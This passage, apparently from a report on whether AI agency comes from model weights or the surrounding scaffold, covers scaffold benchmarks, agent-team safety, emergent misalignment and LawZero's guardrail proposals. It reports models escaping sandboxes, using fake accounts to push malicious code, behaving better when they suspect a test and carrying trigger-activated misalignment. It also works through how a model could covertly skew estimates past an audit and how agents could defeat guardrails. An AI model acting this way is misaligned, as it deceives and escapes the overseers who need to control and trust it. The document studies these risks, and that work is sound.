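These findings fit the view that the deployed system is the right thing to evaluate, since the rankings of systems were stable and many of the rankings of models weren't. But a model with a low figure may still have stable abilities that nobody has identified because it hasn't been tried in enough scaffolds, and on some benchmarks the models kept much the same order across scaffolds. The figures also measure competence, not goals. A model's rank in customer service could change with every scaffold while its goals, if it has any, stay the same.

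### When a better scaffold adds little

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found smaller effects than ARC Prize did. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In early 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and compared the results with those from its own simpler scaffolds. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon. In 2024, METR found that GPT-4 gained much more from OpenAI's further training than from METR's improvements to the model's tools and scaffold.

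The most likely reason for the difference is that METR's simple scaffolds already supplied the essentials, letting a model run commands, see the results and build on its earlier work. The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold of July did not give GPT-5.6 Sol all of these abilities, and restoring the missing ones made a large difference. The effect of a scaffold therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with. Giving a system memory for the first time may greatly change what it can do, even if polishing a plain set of tools may do very little.

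Adding agents can make performance worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 260 controlled configurations in which coordination between agents lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. It also cites work in which a single agent often matched a team of copies of the same model. A team has to split up the work and pass messages, and a mistake in an early message can spoil all the work that depends on it.

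### Conduct in teams

All these results concern how well a system performs. For safety, it matters at least as much whether a scaffold changes how a system behaves, for instance whether it points out a danger.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) examines cooperative teams of agents whose models had all been through safety training. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent doing the same kind of work. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

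Psychologists have known about this effect in people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that bystanders are slower to help in an emergency if they think others are present. Srinivasan and colleagues also draw on Diane Vaughan's study of the organisation behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

Suppose the railway company in the earlier example has three agents with the same weights build its refund software. One writes the code, one tests it and one releases it. The tester notices the program stores passengers' card numbers in a file anyone can open. Its instructions mention a colleague who handles the release, so it reports that the tests have passed and leaves the file to the colleague. The colleague assumes the tester has checked security. A single agent doing all three jobs would have had no one to leave the problem to.

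Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the whole team. Both remedies can be applied by changing the instructions and roles in the scaffold, without retraining. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time isn't enough to show that a team of them is safe. It is weaker evidence about whether the carelessness comes from the team or the weights. An agent in a team receives different input from an agent on its own, so the results fit the explanation that the team caused the problem. They fit equally well if the weights already had a disposition to check less when others are around, perhaps learned from text about people who do the same, and the team triggered it. The difference matters in practice because the second explanation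 suggests that a developer could train the disposition away.

In *Worse Together*, by contrast, each agent serves its own user, and the users' requests compete for shared resources in ways that are easy to overlook. Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone. In four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent.

This can happen without a fault in any agent. For example, two researchers share a computer that has ten free hours tonight. Each has a job that takes eight hours in full, or five in a shorter version that is nearly as good. Each researcher's agent, told to get the best result for its user, books the full version. One job finishes and the other runs out of time. A single agent serving both researchers would have run the two shorter versions. Neither of the separate agents intended to waste computer time, and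 an inspection of either one would have found it doing what it was told.

This resembles Leveson's machine with the access door, where every part works but the whole is still dangerous. The test does not quite isolate the effect of the scaffold, because giving each user a separate agent changes both what each agent knows and whose interests it has been told to serve, and either change might produce the worse outcome. Which one does hardly matters to someone deciding how to deploy such agents, because the two changes usually come together.

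### Models trained to act

Evidence from 2023 on how much scaffolds improve a model was mixed. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same benefit. For most methods the estimate was more than five times the original training compute, and for some it was more than twenty. Some of the methods also changed the weights through a little further training, usually at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. AutoGPT, the best-known scaffold of that year, gave GPT-4 a goal, asked for the next step, carried it out and repeated the process, but it often got stuck in loops or lost track of the task. The group that is now METR tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude that year, and they completed only the easiest of its twelve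 tasks.

Most agents are still built around AutoGPT's basic loop. The models inside it have changed the most. Developers now train them to use tools, reason before each action and keep going through long tasks. OpenAI writes that its models learn to produce private reasoning before they reply or call a tool, and that this reasoning stays in the conversation afterwards, both in training and in its products. Retained reasoning therefore helped GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI had trained the model to use it, whereas the official scaffold removed it.

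The experiments show that a model's surroundings can change both its competence and its conduct, sometimes enormously. But nearly all the models in them had already been trained to act, which limits what we can learn from them about Scientist AI. Taking such a model from 13 to 95 per cent with a new scaffold makes an existing agent more effective, and this may be nothing like making an agent out of a model that only assigns probabilities to statements.

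AutoGPT comes somewhat closer to that case, because GPT-4 had far less training for long tasks than its successors. Its failures suggest that a loop alone may not be enough, but they are poor evidence of a lasting barrier because GPT-4 in 2023 was also much less capable than today's models. We can't tell whether the loop failed because the model lacked practice at acting, as an extremely accurate Predictor would, or because it was too often wrong.

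Schema offers slight evidence in the other direction. It has the model write a program for each game that only predicts what each action would lead to. The program has no preference about the result, and the scaffold uses it to plan, much as the code at the dam used the forecasts. The near-perfect scores show how well a planner can do with accurate predictions. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a model trained to act, wrote those programs and worked out the goal of each game. A scaffold around a bare Predictor would have to get the programs and goals from somewhere else, or find a way to extract them by asking the Predictor questions about what is true.

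## What stays with the weights when the scaffold changes

The ARC-AGI-3 experiments kept the weights fixed and varied the software around them. The opposite experiment keeps the software and tasks fixed and swaps one model for another. If conduct then differs by more than chance, the difference must come from the weights. Showing that the difference reflects a disposition takes further evidence. A disposition is what the weights tend to produce across a range of inputs and scaffolds, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

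### Different models in the same sandbox

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tests its Claude models in sandboxes that it has deliberately weakened, with something useful, such as a password, just outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one such evaluation Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent.

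Anthropic's Siren test, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, measures whether a model reaches outside its sandbox separately from what it does next. Mythos 5 misused outside material, in ways that no reasonable reading of its task allowed, in 25.8 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The newest models still reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They could evidently find a way out but mostly didn't misuse what they found, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for their lower rate of misuse.

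Anthropic ran these models without its products' usual safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic also sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 as Fable 5.2, with stricter protections for cybersecurity and biology. Customers of both products therefore get whatever tendencies the weights have.

In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The evaluation raised the question of why newer models behave better, which Anthropic has not fully answered. Its researchers think that training on boundaries may have helped, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren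 蜜罐系统*. Newer models may also recognise more often that they are in a test. Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model that respects boundaries could get the same score as one that respects them only when it suspects a test, even though their weights give them different dispositions. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

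The last two figures are nearly equal, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least eight times as often as Opus 5.5 did in Siren, so awareness probably isn't the whole explanation. This is only suggestive, because the audits used different scenarios and a model may recognise one test more easily than another.

How often Mythos 5 misbehaved also depended heavily on its scaffold. When Anthropic combined explicit rules about the sandbox, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and a check on each action before it ran, misuse fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5, 杨 reports. These rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but they show that the same weights may produce frequent misuse in one scaffold and almost none in another.

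### Narrow training with broad effects

Successive Claude models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which change in training mattered. Jan Betley and colleagues had more control in a 2025 experiment because they changed one model's weights themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it a little further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives it with a security hole and no warning. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

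On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some of them recommended violence or the subjugation of humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

In one control experiment, the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the misalignment disappeared. Apparently the model had learned from what the original examples implied about the character who supplied the code, and not just from the code.

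In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. Someone who tested the model without knowing about the marker would have found it well behaved, even though its weights still had the disposition to give misaligned answers.

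Later work has found the effect elsewhere. Betley's team published an extended version in *Nature* in 2026 and reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, and could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening that pattern. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic has run an experiment in which flawed training incentives, in this case reward hacking, led to broader misaligned behaviour. Anthropic cautioned that the experiment showed one way this can happen and did not confirm that reward hacking caused the incidents in which its agents had entered real systems.

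Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that weights can affect what a system is disposed to do, but weaker evidence that weights contain goals. Betley's main questions could elicit a statement that the model would like to rule the world, but they did not test whether it would take any steps to do so. Context also mattered, since the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer in a format that looked like code.

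### Effort towards a given goal

Tom Everitt, who worked with Kenton on the mouse and cheese example, came closer to measuring goal pursuit itself in 2025. He and his colleagues tested how fully a language model uses its abilities to reach a goal it is given. Their tasks involved blocks and required a model to gather information, think hard and carry out a plan. They also gave each model the component tasks separately to find out what it could do.

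In essence, the score is

(result achieved − result of random choices) / (result its abilities allow − result of random choices).

Suppose random choices build a tower of height 4, and a model's performance on the component tasks implies that it could reach 10. If it builds a tower of 7, its score is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.5. A clumsier model that could reach only 7, and does, scores 1. So a weaker model can score higher than a stronger one.

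Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its task performance. Encouraging or discouraging prompts changed it only moderately, and most of the models did not make a full effort. Because goal-directedness differs between models but is fairly stable across tasks and prompts, it looks like a property of the weights.

But the researchers supplied the goal each time. The consistent trait was a readiness to work towards whatever goal appeared in the prompt, which is compatible with having no goal of one's own. The result is therefore irrelevant to whether a model has a secret agenda, but it matters a great deal to how easily a model could become part of an agent, because a scaffold needs this readiness.

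### What further training adds to a text predictor

The readiness seems to come from training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Margaret Li and colleagues compared models before and after this further training. The trained assistants were worse at predicting what comes next in ordinary documents. They concentrated probability on phrases that recurred across their answers to the same prompt, as if filling in an outline.

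Li and colleagues suggested that models lose predictive accuracy when they are trained to act, because long coherent answers are easier to write if the model has settled in advance where they are going, whereas a good predictor has to stay open to everything an author might say next. If they are right, a developer who wants the best predictor has a reason not to train it to act. However, their evidence came from the models of 2024, and losing predictive accuracy isn't the same as acquiring a goal.

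Further training may add less new ability than it seems to. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained by reward to solve problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The pretrained models could therefore already produce most of the solutions that the trained versions found, but with lower probability.

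Mistakes do more damage in agent tasks, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, of its attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it finishes fewer than one in 30,000. So a modest gain in reliability at each step can look like a model gaining the ability to act as an agent. Alexander Golubev and colleagues (2025) found a gain of this general kind when they trained an open model by reward to fix real software bugs. Its success rate rose from 20 to 39 per cent. That model had already learned to follow instructions, though, so the comparison doesn't start from a purely pretrained model. Few studies test purely pretrained models on agent tasks, partly because such models often stray from the format that a scaffold requires for tool requests.

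A scaffold could supply some of the missing reliability. If it could detect every mistake and allowed up to three independent attempts at each step, the model that is right 90 per cent of the time would complete a step with probability 1 − 0.1^3, or 99.9 per cent. It would then finish the task 90 per cent of the time. A perfect checker is hard to build, except in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can often check a step.

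### Characters in a text predictor

A pretrained model can pursue a goal at all because it learned from text by people who had goals. To predict how a letter continues, it helps to work out who is writing and what they want. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models do something like this, inferring the beliefs and aims of an author from the text so far. If *a* ranges over possible kinds of author, then

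P(next word | text) = Σ_*a* P(*a* | text) × P(next word | *a*, text).

Suppose 2 per cent of the diaries in a model's training data are by people secretly plotting to take over a company. The sentence "Nobody must find out before Friday" is 50 times as common in their diaries as in everyone else's. When that sentence appears in a prompt, the chance that the author is a plotter rises from 2 per cent to (0.02 × 50)/(0.02 × 50 + 0.98), or 51 per cent. About half the time, a good predictor will then continue the diary as a plotter would, perhaps with the next step of the plan. If a scaffold carries out that step, the system has begun to take over a company.

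It isn't obvious whether this counts as a disposition of the weights. Salt is soluble even while it is dry, and in the same sense these weights are disposed to continue a plotter's diary even if nobody ever gives them one. But the disposition is to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of this diary happens to involve taking over a company. If the diary belonged to a director trying to stop the takeover, the same weights would plan her defence. As with the honest predictor at the dam, the input determines the direction, although here the weights also supply the skill in planning.

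Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) give a good reason not to identify a model with any one of its characters. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout, but a language model may not have settled on one. If we rerun the turn in which it reveals the object, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. A character's goal may be unsettled in the same way, with several aims still consistent with what the model has written.

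Further training can settle what kind of author the model writes as. This account can explain emergent misalignment if fine-tuning raised the initial probability of a malicious author, so that an incriminating sentence in the prompt was no longer necessary. It would also explain why requesting the insecure code for a security class made such a difference, since an assistant who supplies it to a teacher on request isn't malicious. OpenAI's finding about questionable characters fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the model represents authors in exactly this way.

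I̶t seems reasonable to attribute a goal to the weights to the extent that it survives changes in the prompt.

A villainous persona comes mostly from the prompt if it appears only when a user asks for it, and mostly from the weights if it appears in a fifth of unrelated conversations. Many cases will fall in between, a problem LawZero hopes to avoid through contextualization.

### Steering through answers

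So far the danger has come from models that act through tools. Weights with a goal could also do harm in a system that can only give people answers to read.

Suppose an agency asks a question box how likely each of its 5,000 bridges is to need repair, and sends engineers to every bridge at 30 per cent or above. The correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose also that training has left the model with a preference for fewer repairs, and that the agency's rule is available to it. The model can give the correct probabilities for 4,900 bridges and report 29 per cent for the 100 whose correct figure is between 30 and 32. The agency then inspects none of those 100, although about 31 of them need repair.

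An audit would probably miss this. Engineers who later inspected those 100 bridges would expect 29 to need repair and would find about 31, but chance alone typically moves such a count by four or five. The model had no tools and nearly all its answers were honest, yet it changed what happened to 100 bridges. A model that answers in sentences would have more ways to influence outcomes, because it could choose which true facts to mention.

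People respond to this sort of slant. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had participants write about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The researchers set the slant through the prompt, so the experiment shows that text can steer readers, but not that any model's weights contain a wish to do so.

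Unlike in the example of the saboteur at the dam, the goal in the bridge example is in the weights, not in the software around them. Restricting what the model can do still helps, because a model that can only skew a few estimates slightly is less dangerous than one that can send its own instructions to the repair crews.

### Why agency often can't be divided

Even with evidence on both sides, there is often no answer to how much of a system's agency comes from the weights and how much from the scaffold. The following success rates on a long task are invented, and "bare" means that the model gets only a minimal interface.

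| Invented success rates | Bare | With scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| **Strong model** | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

The scaffold adds 6 points to the weak model and 60 to the strong one. The difference between these gains is the interaction:

(70 − 10) − (8 − 2) = 54 points.

The success rate rises by 68 points from the weak bare model to the strong model with a scaffold. If we change the model first, the better weights account for 8 of those points and the scaffold for 60. If we add the scaffold first, the weights account for 62 and the scaffold for 6. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them would credit the weights with 35 points and the scaffold with 33, but this is just a convention for dividing the 54 points that appear only when both changes are made.

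If the effects of the weights and the scaffold had not interacted, the strong model would have reached 16 per cent with the scaffold. The weights would then have added 8 points and the scaffold 6, whichever we changed first, so it would make sense to say how much each contributed.

Anthropic's sandbox results also show a large interaction between weights and scaffold, this time in conduct. The added rules, reporting tool and checks cut misuse by 25.7 points in Mythos 5 but by at most 1.6 points in the newest models, a difference of at least 24 points. How much misuse differs between these models therefore depends on whether the measures are in place.

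A laboratory that tested only the bare models in the table would find two rather poor agents whose scores differ by 8 points. But anyone who already had the scaffold and obtained the strong model's weights would have an agent that succeeds seven times in ten.

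## How a Scientist AI could become an agent, and what is meant to prevent it

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses a Scientist AI to decide how many boxes of a drug to order. Each morning she asks how likely the hospital is to get through the month without running out or throwing any away if she orders 100, 200 or 300 boxes, and she places the order with the best chance. After a few weeks she has a program place the order, and later she has it add each day's stock figures to the next question. The hospital now has a system that compares actions by their likely results, takes the best one, observes what happens and tries again, even though the AI's weights haven't changed and she never set out to build an agent.

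In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently". Their example resembles the pharmacist's program, except that the questions are about what an agent would do. They add that including new observations in these questions could give the system situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances.

The main technical safeguard they propose is a second Scientist AI that acts as a Guardrail and is at least as capable as the AI it checks. They stress that technical measures won't be enough without legislation, regulation and international treaties. A Guardrail also estimates harm rather than agency, so it would let the pharmacist's program run because ordering drugs is harmless, as it would any other agent whose steps all looked safe.

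Bengio and colleagues make a narrower claim in their 2026 paper on the Predictor. They write that the overall system may be agentic "even if the Predictor Q is not", since a scaffold can combine a Guardrail with an untrusted agentic model. Their safety theorem covers only harm caused by a single Predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, agents built on top of it, or interactions between Predictors. Whoever deploys the Predictor is therefore responsible for preventing it from being turned into an agent.

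### Five safeguards and a stolen copy

LawZero's papers propose several limits on deployment. How well these limits work depends on who has the weights, because anyone who steals the weights or downloads them after an open release can run them with different software. The table shows what would then happen to each limit.

| Safeguard | Who maintains it | If somebody else has the weights |
|---|---|---|
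| **Audited scaffold code** | The operator, with an auditor | Lost, because the new holder writes the scaffold |
| **No memory between queries** | The developer, who builds it into the Predictor | Remains, but the new holder can store answers and add them to later queries |
| **Factual queries only** | The operator, through the interface | Lost |
| **No questions about how agents would behave** | The operator, through a filter | Lost |
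| **Restricted access** | The operator and regulators | Lost |

The 2026 paper requires explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, such as whether to release an answer. Acceptable criteria include results on fixed tests and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. The requirement doesn't specify who does the auditing. Its main advantage is that people can read the scaffold's code. An auditor at the dam could have found the saboteur's edit in minutes, but nobody has a reliable way to read a large network's goals from its weights.

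That advantage shrinks if part of the scaffold is a trained model. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component that chooses which tools to use, provided that its training rewards only a better match to the posterior and ignores effects on the world. An auditor would then have to work out what this component had learned, a difficulty that readable code was supposed to avoid.

Of the five safeguards, only the lack of memory remains when the weights are copied elsewhere. It makes a hidden plan harder to carry out but does little to prevent conversion into an agent, because a scaffold can supply the memory, as one did when GPT-6 Astra kept its plans in a text file. The 2025 paper explains that feeding the AI's outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent.

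A lack of memory can also make harm harder to detect. A Guardrail that receives only the current question cannot take into account the 90 related questions the same user asked yesterday. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to include past queries when it asks the Predictor about harm.

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two rules about questions may be enough for a safe public interface. One rule lets users ask only in the factual form, because a question about what somebody would say could produce an imitation of a person who has goals. The Predictor learns both forms in training, so the interface has to block the second, and anyone with the weights could use either. Bengio and colleagues also argue that an accurate Predictor retains enough information to recover, in principle, an ordinary next-word predictor. This would also bring back the characters that such a model can play,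 including the diarist plotting to take over a company.

The other rule bars questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. It does not obviously bar questions about the results of actions. A company barred from asking how a ruthless executive would ruin a competitor could still ask whether a 10 per cent price cut would bankrupt that competitor by June, and then ask about 20 per cent. The questions sent by the code at the dam were not about agents either.

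Read strictly, the rule would also block many useful questions, such as who will win an election. A Guardrail couldn't work under it, because estimating the harm from an answer requires predicting what people will do with that answer. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore add a filter that uses another instance of the Scientist AI to estimate the harm that answering would cause.

They also say that operators will need to restrict access and governments will need to regulate it. An operator can check who its users are, limit their queries and close their accounts. The rules about questions depend on this control because they bind only people who use the operator's interface. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". He concluded that technical safety isn't enough without international agreements.

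### A forecast that comes true either way

The scaffold sometimes has to make a choice that the Predictor cannot make, even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose a financial regulator publishes the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank this week. If the published figure is below 20 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If it is 20 per cent or more, many rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Published forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would therefore both be correct, and any other figure would be wrong.

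In the notation of the 2026 paper, the published number *q* should satisfy

*q* = Q(run | *x*, do(Q̃ = *q*)),

where do(Q̃ = *q*) means that the scaffold releases *q*. The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a run after that release. Here the equation has two solutions. The Predictor can correctly estimate what would follow from publishing either number, but those estimates don't determine which one the regulator should publish. Accuracy doesn't determine it either, because both forecasts are accurate.

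LawZero's papers describe different ways to choose between predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues say the scaffold can choose without considering consequences, for example by picking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the number closest to 50 per cent, the scaffold would publish 90 per cent and start the bank run. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold can instead choose the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. It would then publish 5 per cent if the designers have listed bank runs as a harm.

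The second rule seems better, but it makes the scaffold favour one outcome over another, which is goal-directedness by LawZero's definition. Bengio accepts something close to this. He told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing" whose only goal is to avoid dangerous actions.

A speculator who had bet against the bank might run the same Predictor with a scaffold that chose 90 per cent. His forecasts would be as accurate as the regulator's, so nobody could tell from their track records that he was causing bank runs and the regulator was preventing them. To find out, somebody would have to read the rule each scaffold uses to choose.

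Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a run is 40 per cent if the regulator publishes nothing or a figure below 20 per cent, but a figure of 20 per cent or more prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent. Then any number the regulator publishes will be wrong. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold may release the number with the smallest error, which here is 20 per cent, 15 points too high.

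The 2025 paper describes another approach, asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. This question has a single answer, 40 per cent, which the Predictor cannot use to steer events. But if the regulator then published that answer, the central bank would step in and the forecast would be wrong, although the bank would be safer.

### Harm from many acceptable answers

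The rule for withholding answers compares the harm from releasing one answer with the harm from withholding it. Suppose a burglar asks 100 questions about a museum, such as when its deliveries arrive and how long the police usually take to get there. The system withholds an answer only if it would raise the log-odds of a successful theft by 0.1 or more. Each answer raises them by 0.09, so the system answers all 100 questions.

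An increase of 0.09 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.09. But if the increases add up, the 100 answers raise the log-odds by 9 and multiply the odds by about 8,100. A theft that had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding would then have a 45 per cent chance.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could combine in this way. They treat the safety of the whole series as a further condition, which designers must check or assume for each kind of harm and each deployment.

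Showing the Guardrail the burglar's earlier questions would not solve the problem, because the rule depends only on the difference the next answer makes. After 99 answers, the chance of a theft is about 43 per cent if the system withholds the 100th and 45 per cent if it doesn't. The increase in log-odds is still 0.09, so the system releases the answer.

A limit on the total would work better. If the designers allowed a total increase of 0.5 over 100 answers, they could limit each answer to 0.005, which would block all the burglar's questions but probably many innocent ones too. Or the scaffold could keep a running total and stop answering after his fifth question, since a sixth would bring the total to 0.54. Bengio and colleagues mention both kinds of limit but leave much of the detail to future work.

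The operator would also have to decide whose total to keep. If it kept one for each account, the burglar could open 20 accounts and ask five questions from each. The Predictor has no memory, so it cannot keep these totals itself, and somebody with a stolen copy would have no reason to keep them.

### LawZero's own agent

LawZero now plans to turn a Scientist AI into an agent, something critics once objected would be too easy. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the next step after the guardrail is an "agentic Scientist AI", a capable agent built on the honest Predictor. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had already mentioned a possible path towards safe agents, but Bengio said he could have communicated better, having focused so much on predictors without goals. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says the biggest practical objection to the earlier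 proposal was that the world wants agents.

The design starts from a question like the one at the dam. For each possible action, a program asks the Predictor for

P(user's goal achieved and safety goal achieved | action).

Suppose a fast plan has a 90 per cent chance of achieving the user's goal and a 50 per cent chance of being safe, while a slow plan has a 60 per cent chance of achieving the goal and a 99 per cent chance of being safe. If success and safety are independent, the fast plan has a 45 per cent chance of being both successful and safe, and the slow plan has a 59 per cent chance, so the program picks the slow plan. But if the slow plan had only a 40 per cent chance of achieving the goal, its combined chance would fall to 40 per cent, and the program would pick the fast plan despite its 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. The agent therefore needs a separate limit on harm, which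 a Guardrail can supply.

The same method could produce an agent that chooses scientific experiments. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time if A is true and 10 per cent if B is true. For another experiment, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. The first experiment is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true, and the second only 0.03 bits. A program that always runs the more informative experiment behaves as if it were curious, although the Predictor only supplies the probabilities.

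Bengio's main concern about such agents is that they might find mistakes in the Guardrail. Suppose a Guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that tries 5,000 different harmful plans has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The agent can do this without understanding the Guardrail, just by trying enough plans.

His solution is to make the agent and the Guardrail parts of the same network and train them together, so that training doesn't push the agent towards plans on which the Guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject plans when the estimate was low. In the example, if this check caught nine in ten wrong approvals, the agent would still have a 39 per cent chance of getting a harmful plan through. Much of the protection would have to come from training the agent not to search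 for such plans.

This requires one developer to control both parts. Bengio called the completely adversarial case, in which somebody else builds an agent to defeat the guardrail, "hopeless". LawZero's shorter-term plan raises a similar concern, because companies would put a guardrail around agents they had trained separately by reward. Those agents might learn to get past the guardrail, especially if their training included records of what it had rejected. Bengio presents this guardrail as a way to reduce the risk and gain time, not as a full solution.

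He also said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety argument could provide a similar guarantee for the agent. The 2026 paper doesn't prove such a guarantee and lists safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. It also warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure towards goals that the design is meant to exclude.

Wiblin asked whether such an agent would be good at practical tasks. Earlier language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were poor at navigating web pages until developers trained them much more. Bengio answered that LawZero could train the Predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. This might teach the Predictor which actions work without rewarding it for taking them, but it would have to learn enough from other agents' experience to match models trained on their own attempts.

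Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio's comments on funding partly support the second worry. He expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the best existing models, more than LawZero can afford, and he estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have since awarded LawZero is well short of that. Bengio hopes to show with smaller models that the method makes AI more honest without making it less capable, and then to persuade companies or governments to pay for a larger one.

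### The option of leaving the scaffold off

People can turn a Predictor into an agent, and its own designers intend to. One defence of still training it without goals is that this gives the operator a choice. A model that acquired goals in training keeps them in every product built on it, even a question box like the one that skewed its estimates for 100 bridges. Taking away such a model's tools does not remove its goals. If a Predictor has no goals, an operator who wants only forecasts can leave out the scaffold that acts. An operator who has added one can also remove it, as the pharmacist could by deleting her program and placing the orders herself.

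Bengio and colleagues come close to this defence in the 2026 paper. They write that their design separates the question of who acts from the question of which component must stay honest and non-agentic. Agency can then come from people or audited code, which keeps the system's goals explicit instead of hidden in the weights.

The choice improves safety for a careful operator, but how much it protects everyone else depends on how many people have the weights. If each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of building a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one of 100 holders will build one is 99.4 per cent.

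Competition could also raise the risk from each holder. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies take risks they would otherwise avoid because they fear falling behind. A company that sold only forecasts might lose customers to one that sold agents. After an open release, a hospital could choose to use the Predictor only for forecasts, but that would not stop others from adding a scaffold.

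## How non-agency could be tested, and on what

An operator who runs the Predictor without the scaffold to get only forecasts is relying on a claim about its weights. A passenger using the railway's assistant is relying on a claim about a system, and anyone worried about stolen weights is concerned with a claim about conversion. Different evidence is relevant to each claim, and no amount of testing could establish the claim about conversion in its strongest form.

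### Testing a system as people use it

The claim about a deployed system is the easiest to test, because testers can examine the very arrangement that people use. Suppose the railway claims that its assistant only looks up trains and answers questions. An engineer can read the list of permissions, log every request the model makes and run 3,000 realistic conversations. If the assistant does nothing else in any of them, she can be 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.)

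Her result holds for that model with that scaffold and those permissions, and for passengers like the ones she imitated. If the railway adds refunds to what the system can do, she has to test it again from the start.

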